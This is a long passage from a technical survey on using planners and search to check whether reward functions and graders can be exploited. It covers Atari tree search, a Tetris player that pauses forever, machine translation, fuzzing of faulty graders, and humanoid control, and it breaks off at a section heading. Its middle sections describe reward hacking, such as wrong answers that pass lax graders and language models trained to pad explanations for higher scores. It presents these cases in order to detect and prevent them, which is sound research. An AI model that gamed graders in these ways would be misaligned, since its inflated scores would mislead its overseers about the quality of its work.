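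The dual solution also certifies that every nearly optimal policy meets the task metric. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) develops certificates for similar claims about several goals at once, such as reaching a target with probability at least 0.9 while keeping the probability of an error at most 0.2. A set of visit frequencies can prove that some policy meets all the goals, and a solution to the opposite set of inequalities can prove that none does. These results cover probabilities and long-run averages rather than discounted returns.

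### Why bounds become unavailable

The linear program needs a complete list of states. Without one, a planner that can only run the simulator has to try plans, and there are Aᵀ possible plans with A actions and T steps. With four actions and the 72 steps of the earlier search, that is more than 10⁴³ plans.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even without randomness. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, an algorithm has to try about half of all sequences to have an even chance of finding it. The theorem is about learning, but a planner that can only run the simulator faces the same search. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) also describes an exponential number of simulator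 calls as unavoidable without further assumptions. It shows that far fewer calls are enough if there are few actions and the optimal values are a weighted sum of known features of the state. A designer rarely has reason to assume this about an untested reward.

The number of plans matters less if many of them pass through the same states. Hungry-Thirsty has about 10¹⁵⁵ sequences of 200 actions, but backward induction needs only one calculation for each of the 172,800 combinations of state, action and step. Laidlaw and colleagues also relied on shared states to build exact tables for 155 benchmark environments, including Atari games, some with tens of millions of states. They had to shorten the episodes in some environments to keep the tables manageable. Passing the test in a shortened game wouldn't rule out a loop that is worthwhile only in the full game.

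Listing the states fails when a short description stands for a huge number of them. For a cleaning robot, 30 rooms that are each clean or dirty have more than a billion combinations, before counting the robot's position and charge. According to *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, deciding from such a description whether any plan reaches a goal with a given probability is EXP-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, so no method can be fast in all cases. If the number of steps can grow only moderately with the size of the description, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe also rules out a fast general method.

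Even calculating the exact success probability of a given action sequence is hard in this setting. The designer can still estimate the return of a counterexample plan by replaying it many times, but no comparable method can show that no such plan exists.

These are worst cases, and ordinary benchmarks are often easier. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in about two thirds of the 155 environments, an agent acts optimally if it picks the action that would give the highest return when followed by random actions. A planner could find the optimum there with one step of lookahead and enough random trials. But they could confirm this only because they had the exact solutions. Robot planners often look only a short way ahead, and their plans can't be checked against an exact solution.

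### Evidence and permitted conclusions

The table assumes that the planner uses the true model and the full specification.

| Evidence | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| An unintended plan beats one demonstration | The reward misranks these two behaviours | Whether a better intended policy would win |
| An unintended plan beats an upper bound on J_int | The specification fails | How bad the true optimum is |
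| An intended plan beats an upper bound on every unintended plan | Every optimal policy is intended | Whether an agent will learn one |
| An inexact planner returns an intended plan, with no upper bound | J_int is at least the return of this plan | Whether an unintended plan scores higher |
| A search of all plans up to n steps finds no unintended optimum | The specification passes if episodes stop after n steps | What longer episodes favour |
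| The difference between two options is smaller than the planner's error | The planner can't separate them | Which one is optimal |
| The worst task metric within ε of the optimum is acceptable | Every policy that close to the optimum passes on this metric, from these start states | Faults that the metric leaves out |
| The worst task metric within ε of the optimum is unacceptable, with ε above 0 | Some nearly optimal policy is bad | Whether an optimal policy is bad |

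## Tree search in games and graded text tasks

A planner can use a simulator as the true model even when there are too many states to list, provided the simulator can save and restore its complete state and advance by one action. The planner tries a sequence of actions, adds up the rewards, restores the saved state and tries another. The sequences form a tree, with the current state at the root and a branch for each action.

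Much of the research on this kind of planning uses Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connected planners to an emulator, a program that reproduces the Atari 2600 console. The player has 18 actions at every frame and the game runs at 60 frames per second, so searching every possible sequence of actions one second ahead would take about 10⁷⁵ simulator steps. A planner can examine only a tiny part of this tree, and different search methods tend to miss different plans.

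Game planners usually search from the current state, take the first action of the best plan, and then search again. The designer should judge the resulting trajectory, which can differ from every plan the search produced. In the checkpoint loop at γ = 0.99, a planner at B that looks three steps ahead plans to run one more lap and then enter the goal. After the lap it makes the same plan again, so it never enters the goal.

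### Breadth-first search

Breadth-first search tries every action, then every pair of actions, and so on until it reaches a limit. It misses rewards that come after that limit. Bellemare and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 simulator steps per frame, which was enough to search about a third of a second ahead. In Seaquest, the player has to collect a swimmer and return to the surface before running out of air. Breadth-first search scored 288 there, while a method that searches further ahead scored 5,132.

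Duplicate detection lets the search go deeper by merging action sequences that lead to the same state. Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner (2015), in *Classical Planning with Simulators*, describe the game Freeway, where a chicken earns a point by crossing ten lanes of traffic. Six of the 18 actions move the chicken up, six move it down and six do nothing, so merging leaves three branches. Merging also combines "up, then wait" with "wait, then up" if both lead to the same state. A crossing takes at least 240 frames, or 48 actions at one action every five frames. After n actions the chicken can be at no more than n + 1 heights, so ignoring collisions, the planner has to expand fewer than 1,200 states.

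Merging states can also hide a fault in the reward. Many search programs discard any state they have already seen. In the checkpoint loop, such a program discards A when the robot comes back to it, so it never counts a second bonus and reports the intended route as the best. In a deterministic simulator, a safe rule is to merge two states only if the planner reaches them after the same number of steps, and to keep the path with the higher return so far.

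### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search runs more simulations on branches that have scored well so far. The standard version, UCT, repeats four steps.

1. Selection: starting from the root, it follows the action with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n) in each state. Q is the average return after that action, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the state. The square root favours actions that the search has seldom tried, and c sets how strongly.
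2. Expansion: when it reaches an action it has not tried, it adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Rollout: it plays random actions from there for a fixed number of steps.
4. Backup: it adds the return to the averages of all the actions on the path.

The constant c has to suit the size of the rewards, so a designer who rescales a reward should also rescale c. Bellemare and colleagues chose their value of c using five games and then tested it on 50 others.

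UCT tends to miss rewards that random play hardly ever reaches. On Freeway it scored 0, even with 500 rollouts of 300 frames per decision. Random play moves the chicken up and down equally often, so a rollout almost never makes the 240 upward moves needed for a point. An exploit that needs a long, exact sequence of actions is just as hard to find. UCT also averages returns over rollouts, which can make a narrow exploit look bad because most rollouts near it fail. In a deterministic simulator, the planner should therefore save the best complete trajectory from any rollout so that the designer can replay it.

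### Width-based search

Width-based search keeps only states that are new in some respect. Lipovetzky and colleagues treated each of the console's 128 bytes of memory as a variable with 256 possible values. Their simplest version, IW(1), is a breadth-first search that keeps a state only if at least one byte has a value it did not have in any earlier state. The search therefore generates at most 589,824 states. IW(2) keeps states with a new pair of values, which raises the limit to about 19 billion.

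IW(1) and a related planner usually searched 6 to 22 seconds ahead. With the same budget of simulated frames, IW(1) beat UCT in 31 of 54 games and lost in 19. It scored 31 on Freeway.

However, a search that prefers new states tends to miss loops. In the checkpoint loop, the robot's return to A produces nothing new, so the search discards it at any width. IW(2) finds the extra laps if the designer adds the number of steps taken to the state. According to *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (2019), the search eventually covers the whole state space if the width is large enough. But Lipovetzky and colleagues warn that it can still miss the highest-reward path, because it keeps the first path to each state rather than the best one. *Hierarchical Width-Based Planning and Learning* (2021) also describes widths above 2 as infeasible in most domains unless a budget cuts the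 search short.

| Method | Tends to miss | Ways to spend more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Rewards beyond a short lookahead | Raise the state limit, or start from saved states late in an episode |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Payoffs that need a long, exact sequence | Run more and longer rollouts, or raise c |
| Width-based search | Loops, and new combinations of familiar values | Raise the width, or add the step count to the state |

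### Has the result settled?

A designer should repeat the search with more computation and see whether the behaviour changes, because a poor result may reflect a weak search rather than a flawed reward. In Tennis, for example, UCT scored 3 and IW(1) scored 24, so the game's score does reward playing well. A designer who saw only the weaker results might have concluded that the score favours refusing to play, since breadth-first search scored −24 and the agents that Bellemare and colleagues trained did worse than a policy that pressed nothing and so avoided losing points.

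In other cases, it is unclear whether the reward or the planner's limited lookahead explains the behavior. Lipovetzky and colleagues noticed that their planners did little to avoid losing lives until only one was left. The reward may be at fault, since the game score has no penalty for losing a life. But losing a life also leaves fewer chances to score later, and the planner may not look far enough ahead to account for this. If so, a longer search might lead it to protect every life under the same score.

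One way to check is to double the budget several times, varying the length of the lookahead separately from the number of plans. If the plan changes in kind, for instance from avoiding play to playing well, the test has not settled. If it stays the same, the planner may still be missing the same plans at every budget, as UCT probably does on Freeway, so it is worth trying another method too. On Montezuma's Revenge, breadth-first search, UCT and IW(1) all scored 0, but a search that alternated between new states and high-scoring ones averaged 540. Even if several methods agree, ruling out a better plan that they all missed requires an upper bound on the return of the missed plans.

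Saved states can also give the planner an unfair advantage. If a saved state includes the random number generator, the same "random" events recur after every restore, and the planner can plan around them. When the training environment is random, the designer should change the random seed after each restore and replay the final behaviour with new seeds.

### Murphy's Nintendo player

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a system that derives its objective from a recording of a person playing. The paper appeared at a humorous conference, but the system is real. It reads the 2,048 bytes of memory in a Nintendo console and looks for lists of memory locations whose values generally rise during the recording. It compares two moments by the first location in a list and uses later locations only to break ties, as in alphabetical order.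 With the list (world, level), level 2-1 ranks above level 1-4. The objective combines many such lists and gives more weight to those that rose most between the start and end of the recording.

The planner then searches for good sequences of button presses by trying them in an emulator. It keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of inputs 50 to 800 frames long, built from pieces of the human's input. In each round it tries about 40 ways to play the next ten frames and scores each one by running all the futures from the resulting state. It commits to the best ten frames and replaces the worst futures. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

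The system played Super Mario Bros. well but did terribly at Tetris, where it stacked the pieces badly and cleared no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

Pausing satisfies the objective because it only measures whether certain values in memory rise. Near the top of the screen, every way of continuing to play soon leads to a loss. Pausing prevents the loss, and some of the values may even keep rising during the pause. Murphy suggests this explanation for pauses in another game, Bubble Bobble, where the console's position in the music continues to advance. The planner could press pause because the recorded input included that button, which was needed to get through the menus.

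The objective therefore seems to rank an endless pause above losing, which is a fault if the designer wants the system to play. But the result does not show that the objective ranks pausing above good play. Clearing lines would have earned points, and the score was probably one of the values the objective rewarded. The longest futures covered only about 13 seconds, so the planner detected the loss only when the stack was already too high. Pausing may be optimal from that position but not from an empty board. In Bubble Bobble, the planner paused for about a thousand frames until it found a good future by chance, then resumed and killed three monsters. A stronger search might not have needed to pause.

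Murphy also mistook a fault in the objective for a weakness in the search. Mario kept getting stuck on a ledge with coins in level 1-2, and Murphy spent about six weekends on the problem. While writing the paper, he found that a bug gave credit to lists whose values started high, even if they then fell. After he corrected the weights, Mario collected the coins, jumped down and finished the level.

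### A Tetris score that went backwards

In 2026, the software-testing company Antithesis described a similar mistake in its Tetris search. The program plays random moves from saved positions and keeps the highest-scoring position for each number of pieces played and each column where the last piece landed. The score includes 30 points for each line cleared, the game's points, and terms that favour a tidy stack.

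The search reached level 160 and got no further, even after running for hours longer. The engineer assumed that the game was breaking down at that level. When he printed the line count, he saw it fall from 1,599 to 1,000. His code misread one of the two bytes that store the count, an error that made no difference below 1,600 lines. Clearing the next line therefore reduced the score by about 30 × 599, or 17,970 points, so the search discarded every position in which that line was cleared.

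More computation could not have fixed this, since the search was correctly following a faulty score. The bug had been in the code since 2020, but no earlier run had got far enough to expose it. After the correction, the search passed level 255 and the level counter returned to 0. Printing every term of the reward along a trajectory is an easy check to make before looking for faults in the planner.

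The same account shows how a planner can benefit from foresight. In one late position, the game had dealt noticeably more of the useful straight pieces than of the awkward S and Z pieces. The player's inputs affect the game's random number generator, and Antithesis suggests that the search may have favoured inputs that happened to bring better pieces.

### Exact search in translation

Planning is also possible when the agent is a language model writing text. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action appends one token, usually a word or part of a word, so the transition rules are known exactly. If a program grades the finished text, searching for wrong answers with high scores tests the grader in the same way that searching for unintended plans tests the reward in a game.

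Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, earlier used exact search to find a fault of this kind in machine translation. A translation model gives every possible translation a probability, and a search program looks for the most probable one. The usual method, beam search, keeps only a fixed number of partial translations at each length. As in Ng's speech recognition example, mistakes could come from the search or from the model's scores.

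Stahlberg and Byrne could do an exact search because each extra token lowers a translation's probability. Their program could abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below that of the best complete translation found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU, the quality measure in the table, compares the output with a human translation, and a higher score is better.

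| Search | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token only | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 partial translations | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the model's highest-scoring translation was empty. Three other models had the same problem, including a highly optimised one that scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences. Short outputs tend to score higher partly because a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of only about 0.012, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.02 would score higher.

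Ordinary beam search had missed the fault because it failed to find the most probable translation. Larger beams partly exposed it. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that BLEU peaked with a beam of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short. But even a beam of 100 missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences, so only exact search showed how bad the most probable translations were.

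Stahlberg and Byrne then ruled out empty translations by requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, but many of the highest-scoring ones were still less than half the length of the source. Dividing each score by the length of the translation corrected the lengths. However, exact search with this correction still gave slightly worse translations than beam search without it (36.4 BLEU versus 37.0 on about half the test sentences).

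### Searching for wrong answers that pass

Most graders score only complete answers, so a planner cannot discard partial ones in this way. The designer can instead generate many wrong answers and see which pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this by fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs.

Ray wrote faulty graders for three kinds of task and paired each with a stricter version. One accepted the first number anywhere in a mathematical answer. Another checked that a request to a software tool had the required fields but ignored their values. The third accepted small programs that merely printed the expected result. The table shows the average over ten runs.

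| Task | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the faulty grader | Accepted by the strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool requests | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Small programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

These rates do not estimate how often real graders fail, because Ray built both the faults and the wrong answers designed to trigger them. The strict graders' zeros also apply only to these answers. Ray also tested existing software. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right number without presenting it as a final answer. Whether that is a fault depends on what the task requires. The jsonschema program accepted none of 80 bad tool requests, but it could not read any of them, so the test does not show whether it would reject bad requests it can read.

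Ray then used the faulty graders' scores to guide a search that kept and altered successful answer templates. In arithmetic, the final answers earned an average reward of 0.967, although the strict grader accepted only 15.4% of them. In a separate test, random queries took at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that passed in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-request trials. Such high rates are unsurprising when most of the available answers are wrong but accepted. If 86.9% are, two random picks will include at least one about 98% of the time. Ray did not train a language model, so the experiments show that the exploits exist but not how often a model would learn them.

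When a grader returns only 1 or 0, a wrong answer that passes earns the same maximum reward as a correct one, so training may settle on whichever is easier to produce. If the reward also penalizes length, a short wrong answer that passes can outscore every correct one. The designer should fix the grader and repeat the search. The repeated search should include correct answers in several formats to check that the new grader still accepts them.

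### Graders that accept too much

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with flawed graders on a task whose true score could be calculated exactly. The model had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action by citing the relevant facts. The task had only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out which facts mattered in each one.

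One flawed grader checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. By the end of one training run, this grader gave the model an average score of 0.940, while the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact grader raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

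Before training, the researchers measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the model during training, graders that scored too high on average did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.3. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so there is better evidence that scoring too high does more damage than there is for how much more. Scores that were too low did little harm if the ranking stayed nearly right. For example, one grader with a missing rule scored answers far below their true value, but the model it trained still reached a true score of 0.875.

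Despite this ratio, a grader that scores too low is not always safer. One that misread each possible citation with 30% probability also scored too low on average, and its model ended at 0.641, below the padding model's 0.667. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics problems, in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. The results may differ because random acceptance favors no particular wrong answer, whereas a grader that ignores irrelevant facts rewards padding consistently.

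## Trajectory optimisation for robots and vehicles

Tree search tries actions from a list, but a robot's motors accept any value within a range, so no complete list exists. *Trajectory optimisation* treats the action sequence as a set of numbers and adjusts them until the total cost stops falling. Robotics researchers usually write a cost instead of a reward. From a known state x₀, the planner looks for the actions u₀, u₁, … that minimise

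c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_{H−1}, u_{H−1})

The simulator computes each state from the previous state and action. The *planning horizon* H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. For a humanoid with 19 motors and 50 commands per second, a 0.35-second plan consists of more than 300 numbers.

Most robot planners carry out only the first action of each plan and then plan again, as game planners do. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. Here too, the designer should judge the resulting trajectory.

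### How the planners improve a plan

MuJoCo is a physics simulator that many robotics researchers use. *Predictive Sampling* (2022) introduced MuJoCo MPC, a free program that plans with this simulator in real time. The program offers three planners.

- Gradient descent calculates how the total cost would change if each number in the plan changed slightly, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the cost.
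- iLQG (iterative linear-quadratic-Gaussian control) simulates the current plan and approximates the problem near that trajectory, with linear equations for the dynamics and a quadratic function for the cost. It can solve this simpler problem exactly, working back from the last step as backward induction does. It then tries the correction in the simulator, keeps it if the cost falls, and repeats.
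- Predictive sampling adds random noise to the current plan to make many variants, simulates them all, and keeps the cheapest. It needs no derivatives. Its inventors meant it mainly as a teaching example and found it surprisingly competitive.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used iLQG for a four-legged robot because it gives smoother and more accurate motion. For a robot hand they used predictive sampling, which works better when the cost changes abruptly. REx Lab's *Real-Time Whole-Body MPC for Legged Robots with MuJoCo* presents 2025 work in which a close relative of iLQG and another sampling method controlled real legged robots.

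All three planners search near the current plan, so they can stop at a *local optimum*, a plan that no small change improves. Suppose a car's plan passes a tree on the left and a shorter route passes it on the right. Small shifts to the right make the car hit the tree, so the planner keeps the longer route. Contact with objects causes a similar problem. If the reward depends only on how far a drawer is open, small changes to the hand's path don't change the reward until the hand touches the drawer.

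Planning horizons are short because the planner has to simulate every candidate plan to its end each time it replans. Long plans are also harder to optimise, since a small change to an early step can change every later contact with the ground.

### A correct cost that produces bad driving

A planner can behave badly even when the cost is right by construction. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) simulated a car whose cost penalised collisions, leaving the road, driving on lane lines and falling below a target speed. In the main experiments the planner used the true model, but it looked only five steps ahead in a 15-step task.

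In one scenario, the car started behind a slower one. Changing lanes had the lower total cost, but the car slowed down and stayed in its lane. For example, suppose staying has a cost of 1 per step, and changing lanes has a total cost of 7, all within the first five steps. Staying has the lower cost over five steps (5 versus 7), but the higher cost over 15 steps (15 versus 7). A planner that looks only five steps ahead makes the same comparison every time it replans, so it never changes lanes.

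Jain and colleagues then searched for a different cost that would make the same planner drive better, as measured by the original cost. Their search program ran the planner with 85 sets of weights. The best set penalised the car for staying in the centre of its lane, which pushed it to change lanes and cut the original cost of the drive by 86%. A designer who judged both costs by watching the car would have rejected the original cost, which was correct, and kept the new one. However, a planner with a longer horizon might respond to the new cost by avoiding the centre of every lane.

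The usual remedy for a short horizon is a *terminal cost*, an estimate of the remaining cost after the last planned step. A learned terminal cost reduced the original cost by 60%, and combining it with the new weights reduced it by 80%. A designer can use a terminal cost in the test without changing the specification, as long as it estimates the remaining cost under that specification.

In a second scenario, the planner got stuck in a local optimum. The car had to move into the right-hand lane, but another car was in the way. Starting from a single guess, the planner never found the solution of braking, letting the other car pass and then merging. A new cost function fixed this too, with a 24% reduction. It did so partly by lowering the penalty for collisions, which a designer would not do when trying to describe good driving.

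A longer horizon doesn't help with every failure. In a third scenario, a slow driver ahead will move into one of two lanes, and the car should keep its speed until it can see which. The planner instead slowed the car down and picked a lane, because it optimises a fixed sequence of actions, which cannot depend on what the other driver does later. When the environment is random, a designer should therefore suspect the planner if its plans seem too cautious. Planning with a different cost function reduced the original cost by 49%, but cost functions fitted to fewer than five starting positions often did worse than the original function from new starting positions.

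### Planning with the HumanoidBench rewards

In *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) ran something close to the planning test on three HumanoidBench tasks and concluded that the benchmark's rewards were inadequate. They compared planning with those rewards to planning with extra cost terms, running the planner six times for each.

The benchmark's rewards are public. Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, define the Walk reward on each step as a product of four factors, none of them above 1:

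height × uprightness × effort × speed

The robot gets the full value for height if its head is at least 1.65 metres up, for uprightness if its torso is within about 26 degrees of vertical, and for speed if it moves forward at 1 metre per second or more. The effort factor ranges only from 0.8 to 1, so wasteful movement costs at most 20%. Stand replaces speed with a factor for keeping still. In Push, the robot has to move a box to a target on a table, and the reward is

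1000 × success − (distance from box to target) − 0.1 × (distance from left hand to box)

Meser and colleagues converted each reward r into a cost |1 − r|. In the reshaped version, they added penalties for a low head, a pelvis too close to the feet, fast movement of the centre of mass, a centre of mass that isn't between the feet, an unusual posture, facing the wrong way and large control signals. They added separate terms for the distances between the hands, the object and its target.

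| | Walk | Stand | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | iLQG | iLQG | Predictive sampling |
| Planning horizon | 0.35 s | 0.35 s | 1.0 s |
| Length of a scored episode | 2 s | 2 s | Up to 1 s |
| Computing time on a laptop | 1,484 s for 8 s of motion | 55 s for 2 s | 39 s for 1 s |
| Mean squared joint velocity, benchmark reward | 1.67 ± 0.87 | 1.49 ± 0.23 | 1.66 ± 0.05 |
| Mean squared joint velocity, reshaped cost | 1.45 ± 0.13 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 1.60 ± 0.14 |

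With the benchmark's reward for Push, the robot rushed the box to the target and ended in postures from which it couldn't recover. On Walk, the controller using the benchmark's reward scored fairly well for two seconds. When Meser and colleagues let the episodes run longer, its median reward per step dropped almost to zero, while the controller using the reshaped reward stayed at the maximum of 1.

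Lower joint velocities indicate that the robot moves more smoothly. Only Stand shows a clear difference. The gap of 0.22 on Walk is much smaller than the spread between runs with the benchmark's reward, and the gap on Push is also small.

### Are the rewards at fault?

The reshaped controller scored higher than the other one on all three tasks under the benchmark's own rewards, which is the strongest evidence against blaming those rewards. The behaviour that Meser and colleagues disliked therefore did not maximise the rewards, and the planner had missed a better trajectory.

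The evidence is stronger on Walk, where no trajectory can earn more than 1 per step and the reshaped controller earned about 1 per step throughout the run. Its walk is therefore close to optimal under the benchmark's reward, while falling over is far from optimal.

Reinforcement learning results support the same conclusion. Sferrazza and colleagues trained agents on the unmodified Walk reward, and those trained with the DreamerV3 algorithm reached an average return of about 800. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot's pelvis drops below 0.2 metres. A return of 800 takes at least 800 steps, so these agents must usually have stayed up for most of the episode.

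The short horizon is a better explanation for the falls on Walk. The robot can be modelled as a rigid pole with its centre of mass one metre above its feet. If it starts at rest with a forward lean of 5 degrees, it leans about 8 degrees after 0.35 seconds, which lowers its head by less than 1%. The lean reaches 26 degrees only after about 0.74 seconds. But after 0.35 seconds the fall already has the centre of mass moving forward at about 0.36 metres per second, more than a third of the speed that earns full reward. The reward can therefore count the start of a fall as progress over this planning horizon. The added balance term penalises a lean as soon as the centre of mass moves beyond the feet, so the planner can react in time.

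On the Stand task, an upright robot that keeps still with little effort gets the highest reward. The jitter therefore suggests weak optimisation, and iLQG had only two rounds of improvement per decision. The reward also contributes somewhat to the jitter. It has no term for joint speed, so shaking an arm barely lowers the reward if the body stays still.

Meser and colleagues also argue that the short episodes produce policies that don't keep the robot balanced at the end. That could happen with a learning agent, because a robot that topples in the last tenth of a second of a two-second episode loses at most 5% of the available reward. But a planner that always looks 0.35 seconds ahead makes the same decisions in a two-second episode as in an eight-second one, unless the code gives it the end time. The short episodes therefore probably didn't cause the falls on Walk, although they did keep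 them from showing up in the score.

The two-second limit may not come from the benchmark. Sferrazza and colleagues limit Walk to 1,000 steps and control the robot 50 times per second, which gives 20 seconds. The physics simulator, however, advances in steps of 0.002 seconds, and 1,000 of those last two seconds. Push has a limit of 500 steps, which would last 10 seconds at 50 steps per second, but Meser and colleagues gave it one second, the length of 500 simulator steps. They probably counted simulator steps as control steps. In a 20-second episode, a robot that falls after two seconds gets at most a tenth of the available return. The mistake would also make their comparison with trained agents unfair, because they took those scores from the original study, where the agents had to keep going ten times as long.

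Push is the one task where the specification itself looks faulty. The planning horizon covered the whole one-second episode, so a short horizon can't explain the result. The reward has no term for balance and the episode ends when the box arrives, so falling over afterwards doesn't lower the return. If diving at the box is faster than a balanced push, the dive gets the higher return.

The difference is small, though. If the box is on average 0.3 metres from the target and the hand 0.3 metres from the box, each step loses 0.33 points, so an extra second (50 control steps) loses about 17 points out of 1,000. The reshaped controller scored higher even though it also had to keep its balance, probably because some of the dives missed the target. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the fastest dive with the fastest balanced push. The conversion to a cost also needs checking, because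 |1 − r|, taken literally, turns the success bonus of 1,000 into a cost of about 999. The robot did hurry to the target, so the code presumably handles the bonus differently.

Meser and colleagues recommend longer episodes in which new targets keep appearing. On Push, this would change the optimal behaviour without changing the reward formula, because a robot lying on the floor would miss the bonus for every later target.

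Comparing the formula for the Walk reward with the task description shows other gaps. The task is to keep the forward speed close to 1 metre per second, but the formula gives full reward for any higher speed. The description measures speed along a fixed direction, while the formula measures it relative to the robot's body, so a robot that walks in circles could also get full reward. Nothing in the formula describes a natural gait, which is consistent with the high scores of hopping and rocking policies in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. These gaps are reasons to revise the reward, but they are unrelated to the falls.

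### Checks before blaming the reward

A designer who sees bad behaviour from a trajectory optimiser should make three checks before changing the reward.

1. Lengthen the horizon. Double it until the behaviour stops changing in kind. The computing time for iLQG grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, so planning 1.4 seconds ahead on Walk would have taken about 100 minutes on the same laptop. Sferrazza and colleagues trained each learning algorithm for about 48 hours. Faster tools now exist, such as Hydrax, a planning program cited in *Do My Samples Help?* (2026) that runs sampling methods on a graphics processor. If a long enough horizon is still too slow, add a terminal cost.

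2. Vary the starting guesses. Jain and colleagues normally started the optimiser from three plans (straight ahead, steering left and steering right) and kept the best result. The guesses should differ in kind, for example by including one that brakes first. As with policy iteration, it helps to start once from the intended behaviour, because the planner may move from there to a counterexample plan. Here, though, if the planner stays, the intended behaviour may be only a local optimum.

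3. Score an intended trajectory made by hand. It can come from a recorded human motion or a scripted controller. A designer can also do what Meser and colleagues did and add cost terms until the planner behaves well, then score that trajectory without the added terms. As in Ng's test, the planner is at fault if this trajectory scores higher than the bad plan. If it scores lower, the reward misranks the two, which doesn't yet prove that the optimum is bad.

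All three checks need the complete specification, including the rule for ending the episode. On Push, the same two trajectories can rank in opposite orders depending on whether scoring stops when the box arrives or continues with new targets.

Reporting a task metric alongside the return also helps. *Code to Control* (2026), which tests controllers on MuJoCo tasks, notes that return doesn't always correspond to forward movement because the reward functions differ between tasks. For planners that rely on a learned model, the paper includes a useful comparison that replaces the model with the true simulator and keeps the planning procedure the same. This separates errors in the model from limits of the planner.

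### Previewing rewards written by language models

A planner can show what a reward does within seconds or minutes, so people have used it to correct rewards as they write them. In an early example, Yu and colleagues let users describe a motion in ordinary language. They prompted GPT-4 first to expand the request into a detailed description of the motion, then to turn that description into a reward by setting the weights and targets of ready-made terms. MuJoCo MPC then planned the motion while the user watched and asked for changes. With four instructions, a user got a simulated four-legged robot to stand on its hind legs and moonwalk.

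Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, with ten rewards per task and 50 planning runs per reward. It handled 90% of the tasks reliably, compared with 50% for a method in which the language model combined ready-made skills.

One of their failures shows how easily a planner's limits can be mistaken for a bad reward. Without the step that describes the motion, the language model often wrote a drawer-opening reward that depended only on the drawer being open, with no term for moving the hand towards the handle, and the robot failed. But the best plan under that reward does open the drawer. The planner probably failed because almost none of the random variants it tried touched the handle. Adding a term for the hand's distance to the handle helps the search, and a learning agent would probably need it too.

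More recent work also uses a model to watch the planned motions. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops rewards for a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscles. For each candidate reward, a planner produces a motion in minutes, where reinforcement learning would take hours or days. A vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, compares the new motion with the best one so far and describes the new motion's flaws. A language model then revises the reward. On flat, sloped and rough ground, the simulated body walked farther in ten seconds with the final rewards than with rewards from two earlier automated methods or rewards written by people. With a simulated ostrich, the final rewards did slightly worse than those written by people.

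Other systems still judge each reward by training an agent on it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) trains a policy, measures its success rate, and gives the language model a diagnosis of what went wrong. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has language models derive the performance measures too, so nobody has to define them in advance.

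Planning avoids the training, but the result depends on the planner's limits. Soedarmadji and colleagues describe the planned motion as the optimum of the candidate reward, although their planner, like the others here, is approximate. Their loop keeps the rewards that look best with that planner, much as the search by Jain and colleagues kept a cost that suited a five-step horizon. The chosen reward may contain terms that compensate for the planner's weaknesses, and an agent that optimises it more thoroughly could move quite differently. Before training on such a reward, a designer should replan with a longer horizon and a different planner to check that the motion still looks right.

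## When the simulator differs from the world the agent will meet

A longer horizon and a better planner bring a plan closer to the optimum in the simulator, but the result of the test still holds only for that simulator. The world the agent will meet may follow slightly different transition rules, or contain terrain and traffic that the test environments lacked. The planner may also have used information that the agent won't have.

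### How far a small model error can shift a value

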